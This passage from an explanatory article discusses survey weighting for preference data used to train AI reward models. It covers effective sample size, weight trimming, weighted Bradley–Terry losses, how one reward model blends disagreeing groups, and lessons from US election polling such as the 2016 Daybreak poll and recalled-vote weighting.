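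A second condition, positivity, is that every kind of person in the target population had some chance of taking part. Sarig and colleagues give the example of a survey of North America that reaches only people in the United States. Weighting the respondents cannot make it represent Canadians. An annotation platform that excludes some countries or requires fluent English has the same problem.

The within-cell assumption is hard to test because the missing people's answers are unknown, but it can be partly checked. When Gelman and colleagues weighted a survey of New York City families, they compared the weighted results with census figures for variables they had not used in the weighting, such as home ownership and citizenship. An annotation project could add a few such questions to its sign-up form and make the same comparison. A mismatch would be a clear warning, but a match would be weaker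 evidence, because annotators could match the census on home ownership and still have unusual tastes in chatbot answers.

### Effective sample size and trimming

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because it depends more on a few people. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

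With equal weights, the effective sample size is the number of people. If one person has all the weight, it is 1. In the raking example, the weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to about 197, so the effective sample size is 100² / 197, or about 51. For an evenly divided question, the margin of error grows from about 10 percentage points to about 14. The post-stratification weights are more accurate in this example but more unequal, so their effective sample size is only 43.

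The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish and is a rough guide because it assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers. For preference data, it should be applied to people rather than comparisons. The ten older annotators without a degree have 37% of the total weight between them, and that weight still depends on the views of ten people even if they make 5,000 comparisons.

Weighting can be worth the loss of precision. In a simulated happiness survey by Sarig and colleagues, it reduced the effective size of a sample of 1,000 to 527, but it also cut the error in the average from 7.7 points to 2.9, where the true average was 56.

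Weight trimming limits the loss of effective sample size by capping the largest weights. If a developer caps the weights in the raking example at 2, the effective sample size rises from 51 to 70, but the weighted pool is now 48% young instead of 40%, and 48% of it has a degree. If young and older people are 50 points apart, as in the loan example, the change in the age mix moves the result by about 4 points. Battaglia and colleagues describe the aim as a lower mean squared error, which combines random error and bias. Trimming helps only if it removes more random error than it adds bias.

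Trimming and raking together can produce weights that respect both the cap and the targets, but sometimes only by discarding far too much of the data. In this example, the only weights no larger than 2 that hit both targets are 0 for the 50 young graduates and 2 for everyone else, which discards half the annotators.

### One respondent in the 2016 election

A national poll showed what can happen when weights aren't trimmed. The University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times followed a panel of about 3,000 people through the 2016 US presidential campaign. *Weighting the Daybreak Poll* (Meijer, 2016) reports that they weighted the panel to match the population on sex, age, race and ethnicity, education, household size, family income and vote in the 2012 election. The poll usually showed Donald Trump ahead when other polls had Hillary Clinton leading.

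In October 2016, Nate Cohn of the New York Times traced part of the difference to one panelist, a 19-year-old Black man in Illinois who supported Trump. Miller (2016) quotes the figures in *Illinois African-American Republican teen blamed for huge national poll skew*. In some weeks the man had 30 times the weight of the average respondent and 300 times that of the least-weighted one. His responses alone could improve Trump's national margin by a point and lift Trump's support among Black voters into double digits.

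These figures fit the formulas above. One person in 3,000 with 30 times the average weight has 1% of the total weight, and would reduce the effective sample size from 3,000 to about 2,340 even if everyone else's weights were equal.

The Los Angeles Times defended the poll in *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn't distorting the polling averages* (2016). It said the 19-year-old often changed the national result by less than a point, and that the panel also included a heavily weighted young Black man who strongly supported Clinton. Both had large weights because polls usually include too few people like them. When the newspaper left the 2012 vote out of the weighting, the result typically shifted by one or two points, and in three of the 14 weeks a Trump lead became a Clinton lead.

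The poll's director, Arie Kapteyn, said that the team had deliberately left the weights untrimmed so that the sample would represent groups such as young people and African Americans. In a comment reproduced in *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting* (Gelman, 2016), Kapteyn argued that the result was noisier but unbiased, and that readers should have known from the wide confidence interval for Black voters, about 30 points, not to make much of the swings. Gelman answered that weighted estimates are not unbiased, and that a better statistical model would have given one man less influence.

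The newspaper was right that this one respondent could not explain the whole gap between its poll and the others, but he did account for most of the difference in his subgroup. The final poll had Trump winning the popular vote by 3 points, but he lost it by 2. The Los Angeles Times (2017), in *Today, Trump said the L.A.Times poll 'did a great job. Shocking...'*, reported that USC's own analysis suggested the error came from too many rural voters in the sample. The poll did not weight on rural residence, so this was a failure of the within-cell assumption rather than of one extreme weight.

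### Few traits or many

The poll illustrates a dilemma that Gelman described in a 2018 blog post, *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis*. Pollsters can rake on single traits and miss important combinations, or rake on many combinations and get "hopelessly noisy weights". Adding traits makes the within-cell assumption more plausible but leaves fewer people in each cell. In Gelman's 2007 analysis of a CBS poll, the weights became more variable as he added race, age, education and their combinations to the adjustment. Pollsters have no settled rule for when to stop adding traits, and Gelman describes the choice of traits, cells and caps as partly arbitrary. His solution is multilevel regression, which pulls the estimates for small groups toward those for larger ones.

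The dilemma is not always severe. Andrew Mercer of the Pew Research Center, whose work prompted the 2018 post, replied that adding well-chosen traits to Pew's weights for online surveys had increased the noise only slightly. Pew had also found that the choice of traits matters more than the choice of method. An annotation project with a few hundred people can weight on fewer traits than a large survey can, so it has more reason to choose ones related to preferences. Li and colleagues' study found large gaps in agreement between religious groups, so weighting by religion may be more useful than dividing age into finer groups.

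### From weights to a training loss

A developer has to build the weights into reward model training, rather than apply them to an average as a pollster does. There are three common ways to do this.

The most direct way to apply the weights is to multiply each record's term in the loss by the annotator's weight. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights the training data of reward models to make better use of mixed sources, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes the same form of loss to reduce the influence of inconsistent answers. Demographic weights are calculated per person, but the loss counts records, so an annotator's total influence also depends on how many comparisons they make. Suppose a young graduate with a weight of 0.35 makes 50 comparisons and an older annotator with a weight of 3.73 makes five. Their total influence is then almost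 the same, at 17.5 and 18.7, although the weights were meant to give the older annotator more than ten times as much.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, which takes its weights from a lottery for citizens' panels, solve this by dividing each annotator's weight by their number of comparisons. Write w for the annotator's weight and N for the number of comparisons that person made. The loss is then:

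L = −Σ (w/N) log σ(r(x, c) − r(x, d)) / Σ (w/N)

Both sums run over all the records. Dividing by the total weight keeps the loss on the same scale as an unweighted one. Since training processes the data in small batches, Sana and colleagues do this division within each batch, so that a batch with several heavily weighted annotators doesn't cause an outsized update. The batches have to be reasonably large for this to work, because in a batch with a single record, the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out.

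The second way is to copy records, as PAIR does. Weights of 0.35, 1.14 and 3.73 are roughly in the ratio 1 to 3 to 11. If all annotators made the same number of comparisons, copying their records 1, 3 and 11 times would give a dataset that is 39% young, close to the target of 40%. Copying introduces some rounding error and, in this case, makes the dataset 2.8 times as large.

The third is to resample. At each step the training program picks an annotator with probability proportional to their weight, then picks one of that person's comparisons at random. Sana and colleagues point out that this gives the same expected loss as multiplying by the weights.

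Reweighting and resampling can produce different trained models even when the expected loss is the same. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) compared the two methods on a problem with one parameter and two groups. The second group was 60% of the population but only 10% of the sample, so its members had a weight of 6. The loss had two low points, and the deeper one suited the second group. Training that started near the deeper point stayed there with resampling, but soon jumped to the other point when the losses were multiplied by the weights.

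The two methods differ in the size of individual updates. Resampling draws members of the second group often, with an ordinary update each time, while multiplication leaves them rare but makes each of their updates six times as large, which can destabilize training. An and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with regression, classification and a reinforcement-learning task, but they did not train reward models. A lower learning rate reduces the problem, so extreme weights are a reason to check that training is stable rather than to rule out multiplication.

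None of these techniques adds information. Resampling repeats the judgments of the same ten older annotators, and the effective sample size stays at 51. Weights also apply to everything a person contributed. In a dataset like PRISM, where participants wrote their own prompts, weighting an older annotator by 3.73 also multiplies the influence of the topics they chose by 3.73. If only three people judged each pair of answers, weights that balance the whole pool don't make each group of three representative.

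## What a single reward model learns from groups that disagree

For any pair of answers, annotator weights affect a reward model only through the weighted share of choices that favor the first answer. That share determines the gap between the two answers' rewards.

### From the weighted share to the reward gap

Take one prompt with two answers, 1 and 2. Let p be the total weight of the records in which annotators chose answer 1, divided by the total weight of all records for the pair. Let g be the reward gap. The weighted Bradley–Terry loss is:

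L(g) = −p ln σ(g) − (1 − p) ln σ(−g)

The slope of this function is σ(g) − p. The loss falls as long as σ(g) is below p and rises once σ(g) is above it, so the minimum is where the two are equal. Solving σ(g) = p for the gap gives:

g = ln(p / (1 − p))

The trained model thus predicts that an annotator will pick answer 1 with probability p, the weighted share in the data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves more generally that training brings the predicted shares as close as possible to the observed ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Pairs that appear more often count for more. If some set of scores matches every share exactly, training on unlimited data finds it.

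Suppose 90% of group A and 20% of group B prefer answer 1. The gap then depends on how much weight each group has:

| Weight of A / B | Weighted share for answer 1 | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 76% | 1.15 |
| 60 / 40 | 62% | 0.49 |
| 40 / 60 | 48% | −0.08 |

The sign flips when A's weight falls below 3/7, or about 43%. Nobody's opinion differs between the rows of the table.

The last stage of training can magnify even a modest reward gap of 0.49. According to the formula behind DPO, the ideal language model multiplies the original odds of giving answer 1 by exp(g/λ), where g is the reward gap and λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If the original model gave both answers equally often and λ is 0.1, the trained model gives answer 1 about 99% of the time with 60/40 weights and 31% of the time with 40/60 weights.

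### Populations that the gap cannot distinguish

Compare the polarized groups, weighted 60/40, with two groups that each prefer answer 1 in 62% of comparisons. Both cases have a weighted share of 62% and therefore a reward gap of 0.49. The whole loss function is also the same, because it depends on the data only through the weighted share p. More annotators or a larger network would not help the reward model distinguish the two cases.

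If a chatbot always gives answer 1, 62% of users in either population get the answer they prefer. Knowing a user's group would not improve on this in the united population. In the polarized population, however, 80% of group B get the answer they like less, which the single score does not show. Giving answer 1 to group A and answer 2 to group B would raise the share of users who get their preferred answer to 86%.

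Combining the groups can hide changes in their preferences in the same way. Suppose that by the next round of data collection, B's preference for answer 1 has risen from 20% to 40%, while A's has fallen from 90% to about 77%. The difference between the groups has shrunk from 70 points to 37. With separate reward models, A's gap would fall from 2.20 to 1.19 and B's would rise from −1.39 to −0.41. With 60/40 weights, the combined share is still 62% and the combined gap is still 0.49.

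Any single score discards this information, with or without weighting, because it merges the two groups' choices into one share. An unweighted pool in which A happens to supply 60% of the records gives exactly the same result. Weights can still mislead, because people can easily take "weighted to match the population" to mean that the model represents each group in the population. But a developer who has computed demographic weights has already recorded who belongs to which group, and can calculate the 90% and the 20% from the same file.

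### How real reward models treat divisive pairs

The formula describes what a reward model would learn from unlimited data. In practice, the model often has only one label per pair and has to infer from similar pairs how divided people are. Large networks can also fit individual records so closely that reweighting loses some of its effect.

In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether reward models can identify divisive pairs. They used two datasets with several annotators per pair and counted a pair as diverging if annotators chose different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverged. The disagreements were between individual annotators, and the researchers traced most of them to factors such as length, format and ambiguous prompts.

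One of their reward models learned to predict helpfulness scores from 1 to 5. On HelpSteer2, its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.22 when they diverged. Some of that gap on diverging pairs is justified, because they include pairs on which annotators split three to one. But the difference was 1.34 when annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, so the model did not treat the most divisive pairs as close calls.

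That model learned from labels combined by majority vote, which exaggerates agreement. If 62% of people prefer answer 1, a panel of three will choose it 68% of the time, which raises the reward gap from 0.49 to 0.74. Larger panels raise it further. Training on every label separately avoids this effect, but Zhang and colleagues found that it did not solve the problem. On MultiPref, it lowered the average predicted probability of the favored answer from 0.79 to 0.67 even for pairs that annotators agreed on. The model became less confident in general and did not learn to identify the divisive pairs.

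### Reasons to want a population average

Developers sometimes need an average, even though it hides disagreement. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, point out that a chatbot may be unable to identify what type of user it is serving. On questions of truth or safety, a widely accepted answer may also matter more than individual taste.

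Shirali and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for averaging the groups' scores. Comparisons show how much more a person likes one answer than another, but not how satisfied the person is overall. Adding 10 points to all of group B's scores would not change any of its choices. But a rule that maximizes the score of the worst-off group, as MaxMin-RLHF does, could then pick a different answer even though the data is the same. The extra points would not change which answer has the highest average, because they raise every answer's average equally. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores have this property, and they consider an average that counts everyone equally the natural choice.

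Demographic weights suit this goal, but the same paper acknowledges that choosing the goal is a social and political decision. A policymaker might prefer to give disadvantaged people more weight.

### Average choices and average utility

The argument above supports averaging how much people like each answer, which economists call average utility. A reward model instead learns from how often people choose each answer, and the two averages can rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders.

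If everyone within a group has the same tastes and their choices vary at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, group A's reward gap is 2.20 and group B's is −1.39. With the 40/60 weights, the average gap is 0.4 × 2.20 − 0.6 × 1.39, or about +0.05, so answer 1 has slightly higher average utility. Yet the reward model fitted to everyone's choices has a gap of −0.08 and scores answer 2 higher. This happens because the logistic curve flattens near 0% and 100%, so a strong preference changes the share of choices by less than its strength would imply.

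No method can correct this reliably if the data contains only one anonymous choice per person. Suppose everyone in a second population picks answer 1 with a probability of 48%, so that answer 2 has the higher average utility, by 0.08. In both populations 48% of choices go to answer 1, so the data is the same, but the better answer is different. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved such a result for people who always choose the answer they like more, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous model of random choice.

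Group labels would help in this example, because a developer could fit a reward model for each group and average the gaps. In real annotation data, though, most disagreement is between people with the same recorded traits, so each group's model would still hide disagreement within that group.

The standard fit also adds its own weights. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that when the differences between answers' features follow a normal distribution, the fit recovers a weighted average of people's utilities, up to a scaling factor. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. This variance is 0.09 for someone who picks a given answer 90% of the time and 0.25 for someone who is undecided. These weights multiply the demographic ones, so giving more weight to a small group with strong views may have less effect than the developer intended.

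Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. A reward model trained on all customers' choices discourages the topic, although the information helps the poorer students far more than it bothers the others. Weighting the data to match the target population would help only partly if low-income students are a minority there too. But the researchers warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so it may be good to discount strong views somewhat.

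### Several answers and the Borda count

With three or more answers, the scores have to fit several pairs at once, which is usually impossible when groups disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if all pairs are equally likely to be compared and the data is unlimited, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that produces the same ranking.

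The theorem covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that influences an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity.

Suppose the question about the brother's loan has three possible answers: refuse, lend a small sum, or lend the full amount. 60% of the annotators rank them in that order, from best to worst. The other 40% rank the small loan first, the full loan second, and refusal last.

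| Answer | Preferred to refusal | Preferred to small loan | Preferred to full loan | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Small loan | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Full loan | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The small loan gets the highest Bradley–Terry score, although a clear majority prefers refusal to both alternatives. Its score is about 0.31 above refusal's, so the model predicts that 42% of people would choose refusal over the small loan, when the true figure is 60%.

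This may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks the small loan last. But the result also depends on which answers the developer samples. If full loans make up less than a fifth of the sampled answers, refusal wins. Demographic weights don't prevent this, because they rebalance the annotators without changing the mix of answers. The rule also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% falsely ranked the full loan above the small one, the small loan's Borda count would fall to 40% and refusal would win.

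Shirali and colleagues checked how often the choice of alternatives could matter, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research surveys. They estimated each group's scores from its survey answers and calculated the resulting Borda counts. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the winner for 136. In half of the cases, shifting 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough.

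An experiment with real preference data shows the same kind of compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset in which half of the comparisons were judged on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. They tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 52% of cases, compared with 4% for the model trained only on the harmlessness data and 25% for a model trained on both. The annotators in this case disagreed because they had different instructions, which were not part of the reward model's input.

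### How far the result can fall short

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured the possible loss in average utility as "distortion". This is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the trained policy's average utility, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 means no utility is lost, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half of what was possible.

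They put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that a person prefers answer x to answer y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A higher β means that choices follow utilities more reliably. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

At β = 5, a person picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99% of the time. The bound is then about 2.5, so in some populations any method may achieve only 40% of the highest possible average utility.

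The proof uses a small group with a strong preference. Suppose 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. With β = 5, the minority's strong preference almost exactly offsets the majority's weak one, so every comparison is about 50/50. The data therefore can't be used to identify the special answer, even though its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

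Standard RLHF can do worse than this bound. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, its worst-case distortion at β = 5 is more than 2.5 but at most 6.4. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with β. This happens when most comparisons involve an answer that the original model almost never gives. Training fits those comparisons better than the rarer ones, so the rarely compared answers are scored in the wrong order. The penalty then restricts the model to those answers.

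By contrast, a method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest distortion possible from one comparison per person. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat on average in direct comparisons, and it doesn't assign each answer a single score.

These are worst cases, and ordinary errors can be much smaller. When Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of users who preferred long, medium or short text, a standard reward model correctly ranked 89.6% of test pairs by average utility.

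### Ways to recover average utility

Researchers have proposed several ways around the impossibility result, each needing an extra assumption or extra data. Aouad and colleagues assume that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Under this assumption, the answer most people prefer also has the higher average utility, so their "sign estimator" trains the model only to match the majority's choice on each pair. In a simulation based on digital copies of real people, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% of cases to 8%. The assumption fails when a small group cares much more than everyone else, as in the Pell Grant example.

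Even without symmetry, having each person judge the same pair twice separates a polarized population from one where everyone has the same chance of picking answer 1, which a single choice per person cannot do. Suppose choices vary at random within each group, as before. With 60/40 weights, 50% of people in the polarized population would pick answer 1 both times, compared with 38% if everyone had a 62% chance of picking it.

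*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) derives how many repeats are needed to rank AI models by average utility. The number grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two models. The paper also proves that no method can improve on this growth rate. One of its methods randomly varies the number of repeats, and in a synthetic experiment it needed between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person and task on average.

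The method assumes that each repeat is an independent choice. People may instead remember their first answer and stick to it, which would make their preferences look stronger than they are. Repeats are also scarce in existing data. A 2024 dataset from the model-ranking site LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Gölz and colleagues showed that extra comparisons don't remove the distortion in standard RLHF, which ignores which choices came from the same person.

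Recording which annotator made each choice is useful even when no comparison is repeated exactly. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of comparisons by the same annotator to estimate how much preferences vary, then add a correction to the DPO loss. In a small synthetic test, the correction moved the trained policy towards the answers with the highest average utility.

Response times could provide similar information from a single anonymous choice. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that they take almost no effort to collect, and *ResponseRank* (2025) uses them as a signal of how strong a preference is. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that response times can make it possible to recover average utility.

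The proof relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a boundary and the person decides. A stronger preference makes the evidence build up faster, so a quick choice suggests a strong preference. The method uses each choice and its response time to estimate that person's utility difference, then averages the estimates.

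In simulations, the standard Bradley–Terry fit's error stopped shrinking as the data grew, while the new method's error kept falling. The researchers also tested both methods on real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They scored how closely each method's estimate matched the participants' average preferences, with 1 being a perfect match. The new method scored about 0.998 and the standard fit about 0.994, so the practical gain was tiny.

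Inferring preference strength from response times would be harder with long chatbot answers, because much of the response time is reading time. The method also assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. If older annotators are more cautious, it would wrongly treat their slower choices as weaker preferences and reduce the influence of a group that demographic weights might be meant to strengthen. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but standard preference datasets don't yet record response times.

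Even perfect knowledge of average utility would not protect every group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated comparisons from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They measured distortion for six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, by comparing each group's satisfaction with what the best single policy for that group would achieve. Compared with serving coffees at random, Nash learning on the whole population raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups. Its distortion for the worst-off group was 1.28, compared with 1.12 for random service and 1.08 for a policy that accounted for group membership.

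## What election polling shows about weights and subgroups

No official record shows which of two chatbot answers the public prefers, so researchers can rarely check whether weighting made a pool of annotators more accurate. Pollsters have better checks, because officials count the votes soon after the last polls, and censuses and personnel records show the membership of many groups. Ballots are secret, however, so there is weaker evidence of how each group voted. Estimates of the Hispanic vote, for example, come from exit polls, other surveys and voter files, which are lists of registered voters that show who turned out.

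### Small groups in a national sample

The Cooperative Election Study (CES) surveyed about 60,000 Americans in 2024. Its weights make the sample match the adult population of the country and of each state on traits such as age, sex, education, race and past presidential vote. In *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys*, Soler checked whether small groups within the survey were representative too. Men made up 53% of the respondents who said they had donated blood, but 46% of donors in data from America's Blood Centers. Black people made up 13.5% of the crime victims in the survey and 26% of those in FBI data.

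National weights don't prevent such mismatches, because raking a whole sample doesn't ensure that the groups within it match their own targets. Soler therefore raked five groups separately, starting from the national weights. The targets for federal employees came from government personnel data on sex, education, race, age and whether they were in the Washington area. The results for four of the groups were:

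| Group and measure | National weights | Group's own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Blood donors, Democratic vote | 49% | 48% |
| Crime victims, Democratic vote | 40% | 42% |
| Federal employees, Democratic vote | 48% | 57% |
| Military personnel, Democratic vote | 36% | 33% |
| Military personnel, conservative | 43% | 53% |

A large error in a group's makeup doesn't always change the group's estimate much. The survey's crime victims included only half the right proportion of Black people, yet correcting this along with age and sex moved the victims' vote by just two points. For federal employees, the correction turned an even split into a clear Democratic majority. An analyst who looked only at the national totals could not have known which group's estimate would move.

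The 57% and 53% are unverified, since no record shows how federal employees vote or how soldiers describe their politics. Soler's weights match more of each group's traits but still depend on the within-cell assumption.

### The choice of traits and the choice of method

Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, compared weighting methods for the Pew Research Center, using more than 30,000 interviews from three online panels. People had chosen to join these panels, and many annotators are recruited the same way. The researchers compared raking with two more elaborate methods, propensity weighting and matching. Propensity weighting models how likely each kind of person is to be in the sample, and matching keeps only the respondents who most resemble members of a representative dataset. They tested the three methods alone and in combination,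 once with demographic traits only and once with party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity added.

They then compared the results with 24 figures from high-quality federal surveys. The unweighted answers were off by an average of 8.4 percentage points, and no procedure brought this below 6, so about 70% of the bias remained. Weighting on the political traits as well as demographics reduced the average error by 1.4 points more than weighting on demographics alone. No elaborate method improved on raking by more than 0.3 points. Increasing the sample from 2,000 people to 8,000 cut the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but left the bias at 6.3 points.

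The benefit of weighting by political traits depended on the subject. On questions about political engagement, the average error was 22.3 points before weighting. Demographic weights reduced it to 19.4, and adding the political traits reduced it to 10.6. On questions about personal finances, the same traits made the estimates slightly worse. This is a problem for reward models because developers usually give each annotator the same weight on every kind of prompt. Weighting by a trait may reduce error on political questions but not on questions about cooking or debt.

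Strength In Numbers' *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party* (2026), a later analysis of the CES, shows how much leaving a trait out of the weights can matter. It reweighted the raw data from 2024. With demographic weights alone, Donald Trump had 43.2% of the two-party vote, compared with an actual 50.7%. Adding party identification raised the estimate to between 48.4% and 50.0%, depending on how the analysis treated independents who lean towards a party. The same change helped less in the 2020 data, raising Trump from 41.9% to about 45%, still short of the actual 47.7%.

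Some of the remaining error may come from people who lie or answer carelessly. *Exploring the Assumption That Online Opt-in Respondents Are Answering in Good Faith* (Kennedy) reported on six samples of about 5,000 people each, which Pew had weighted on 12 variables. In the opt-in samples, estimates for young adults and Hispanic adults were off by more than 10 points on average. In the samples recruited through random postal addresses, accuracy varied little between groups.

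About 4% of Hispanic adults have served in the military, according to the benchmark, but 29% of the Hispanic respondents in the opt-in samples said they had. Kennedy suspects that some respondents claim whatever traits might qualify them for more surveys, and that some were not Hispanic. The CES is not a random sample either, so false claims like these could explain part of what Soler found. Reweighting can't remove them, because it treats the recorded traits as true. If a developer gives a scarce group of annotators a weight of 4, anyone who falsely claims to belong to it also counts four times.

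### The apparent swing of October 2012

When two polls taken weeks apart give different results, people may have changed their minds, or different people may have answered. In mid-September 2012, President Barack Obama led Mitt Romney by about 4 points. After the first debate on October 3, which commentators thought Obama had lost, Romney led in nine of the 12 polls over the next week.

Gelman, Goel and colleagues argued in *The Mythical Swing Voter* (2016) that most of this swing came from a change in who answered the polls. In Pew's polls, Obama's support fell from 51% to 46%, but the share of respondents who said they had voted for him four years earlier also fell, from 47% to 42%. Because Pew interviewed different people each time, its polls could not show whether Obama's voters had changed their minds or stopped answering.

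To separate these explanations, Gelman and colleagues used a panel recruited through the Xbox gaming console. It included 83,283 people who had answered at least once before the debate and had stated their party, ideology and 2008 vote on their first visit. Of the panel, 93% were male and two-thirds were under 30, so the researchers adjusted it with multilevel regression.

When the researchers adjusted only for demographics, Obama's support fell by six points in the four days after the debate, much as it did in the media polls. When they also adjusted for party, ideology and past vote, it fell by only two or three. Democrats had become less willing to answer than Republicans of the same age, sex, race, education and state. From the 12,425 people who answered both in the week before the debate and in the week after, the researchers estimated that only 0.5% of the electorate had moved from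 Obama to Romney, and 0.2% the other way.

A separate panel run by the research organization RAND supports this account. About 80% of its members answered each survey, so the mix of respondents could not change much. Obama's share of the two-party vote never fell below 51% in the RAND panel, while in Pew's polls it dropped from 55% to 48%.

Weighting on party therefore removed a false shift that demographic weights had left in place, but it could also remove a real one. If everyone who abandoned Obama also stopped calling themselves a Democrat, weighting each poll to a fixed share of Democrats would show no change in his support. Gelman and colleagues avoided this by using the party that people had named before the debate. The results were similar when they repeated the analysis on first-time interviews, in which people gave their party and their voting intention together, so party identification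 probably changed little in those few weeks.

The targets in this study came from the 2008 exit poll, so the researchers assumed that the 2012 electorate would look like the one in 2008. That was fairly safe, because Democrats had made up 37% to 39% of voters in every presidential election since 1984.

### Weighting on a remembered vote

Many pollsters now weight their samples by how people say they voted in the last election, as the Daybreak poll did in 2016. A past vote can't change, but people can misremember it, and different people may vote in the next election.

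Political Wire's *polling decision leads to two distinct stories of election* (2024) quotes Nate Cohn of the New York Times, who wrote in October 2024 that the choice of whether to weight on recalled vote had produced "two parallel universes of political polling". In polls that did not use recalled vote, Kamala Harris led narrowly nationwide and had an edge in the northern battleground states. In polls that did, she had a clear national lead, but the battlegrounds were very close, much as in 2020. Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 points and carried every battleground, so the first set of polls was more accurate on the national vote and the second was more accurate in the northern battlegrounds.

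In a comment on Gelman's blog post *A question for Nate Cohn at the New York Times* (2024), Cohn argues against weighting polls by recalled vote because people tend to say that they voted for the winner. In polls before the 2004 election, respondents recalled voting for George W. Bush over Al Gore by 7 points in 2000, although Gore had won the popular vote. Weighting on those recalled votes would have given Gore's voters extra influence and put John Kerry ahead in the 2004 election, which Bush won.

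One of the blog's readers illustrated the error with five voters. Three voted for party 1 last time and two for party 2, and all five plan to vote the same way again. But one of party 2's voters remembers having voted for party 1. Since four of the five now say they voted for party 1, weighting to the true 60/40 result gives those four a weight of 0.75 each and the fifth a weight of 2. This lowers party 1's support from the correct 60% in the raw sample to 3 × 0.75 / 5, or 45%, which creates a false swing of 15 points.

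Smaller memory errors can matter in a close race. If 52 of 100 people voted for the winner and four of the other 48 say they did too, the same calculation puts the winner's party at 48.3%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Another reader quoted Cohn's figures for how recalled-vote weighting would have changed recent polls by the New York Times and Siena College. The last column gives the election result:

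| State | Without recalled vote | With recalled vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Harris +4 | Trump +1 | Trump +1.7 |
| Michigan | Harris +1 | Trump +1 | Trump +1.4 |
| Wisconsin | Harris +2 | Trump +1 | Trump +0.9 |
| North Carolina | Trump +3 | Trump +6 | Trump +3.2 |
| Arizona | Trump +5 | Trump +3 | Trump +5.5 |
| Georgia | Trump +4 | Trump +6 | Trump +2.2 |

The weights helped Trump, who had lost in 2020, in every state except Arizona. They would have brought the polls closer to the result in three states and further from it in the other three. Opinion could have changed between these polls and election day, so the comparison doesn't settle which approach was better.

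Gelman asked whether weighting on recalled vote always helps the party that lost the last election, since a colleague had found counterexamples. Cohn answered that it is only a tendency. A 2020 ABC/Washington Post poll of Wisconsin had Joe Biden ahead by 17 points. Weighting on recalled vote would have cut his lead to 12, even though his party had lost in 2016. Biden won the state by less than one point. The raw sample was so Democratic that even a flawed correction would have improved it.

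Cohn also suggested why the average of polls weighted on past vote looked so much like the 2020 result. Pollsters worried about a very Democratic sample are more likely to adopt the method, and their online respondents tend to be politically engaged people who rarely switch parties. If everyone in a sample voted last time and nobody has switched, weighting on past vote will reproduce the last election's result.

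Gelman replied that pollsters should still adjust for partisanship, using recalled vote if that is the measure they have. But he thought simple weighting was the wrong way to do it, and that the adjustment should account for known errors in people's memories. He and Cohn agree that these errors exist, so the practical question is whether they are larger than the bias the weights remove.

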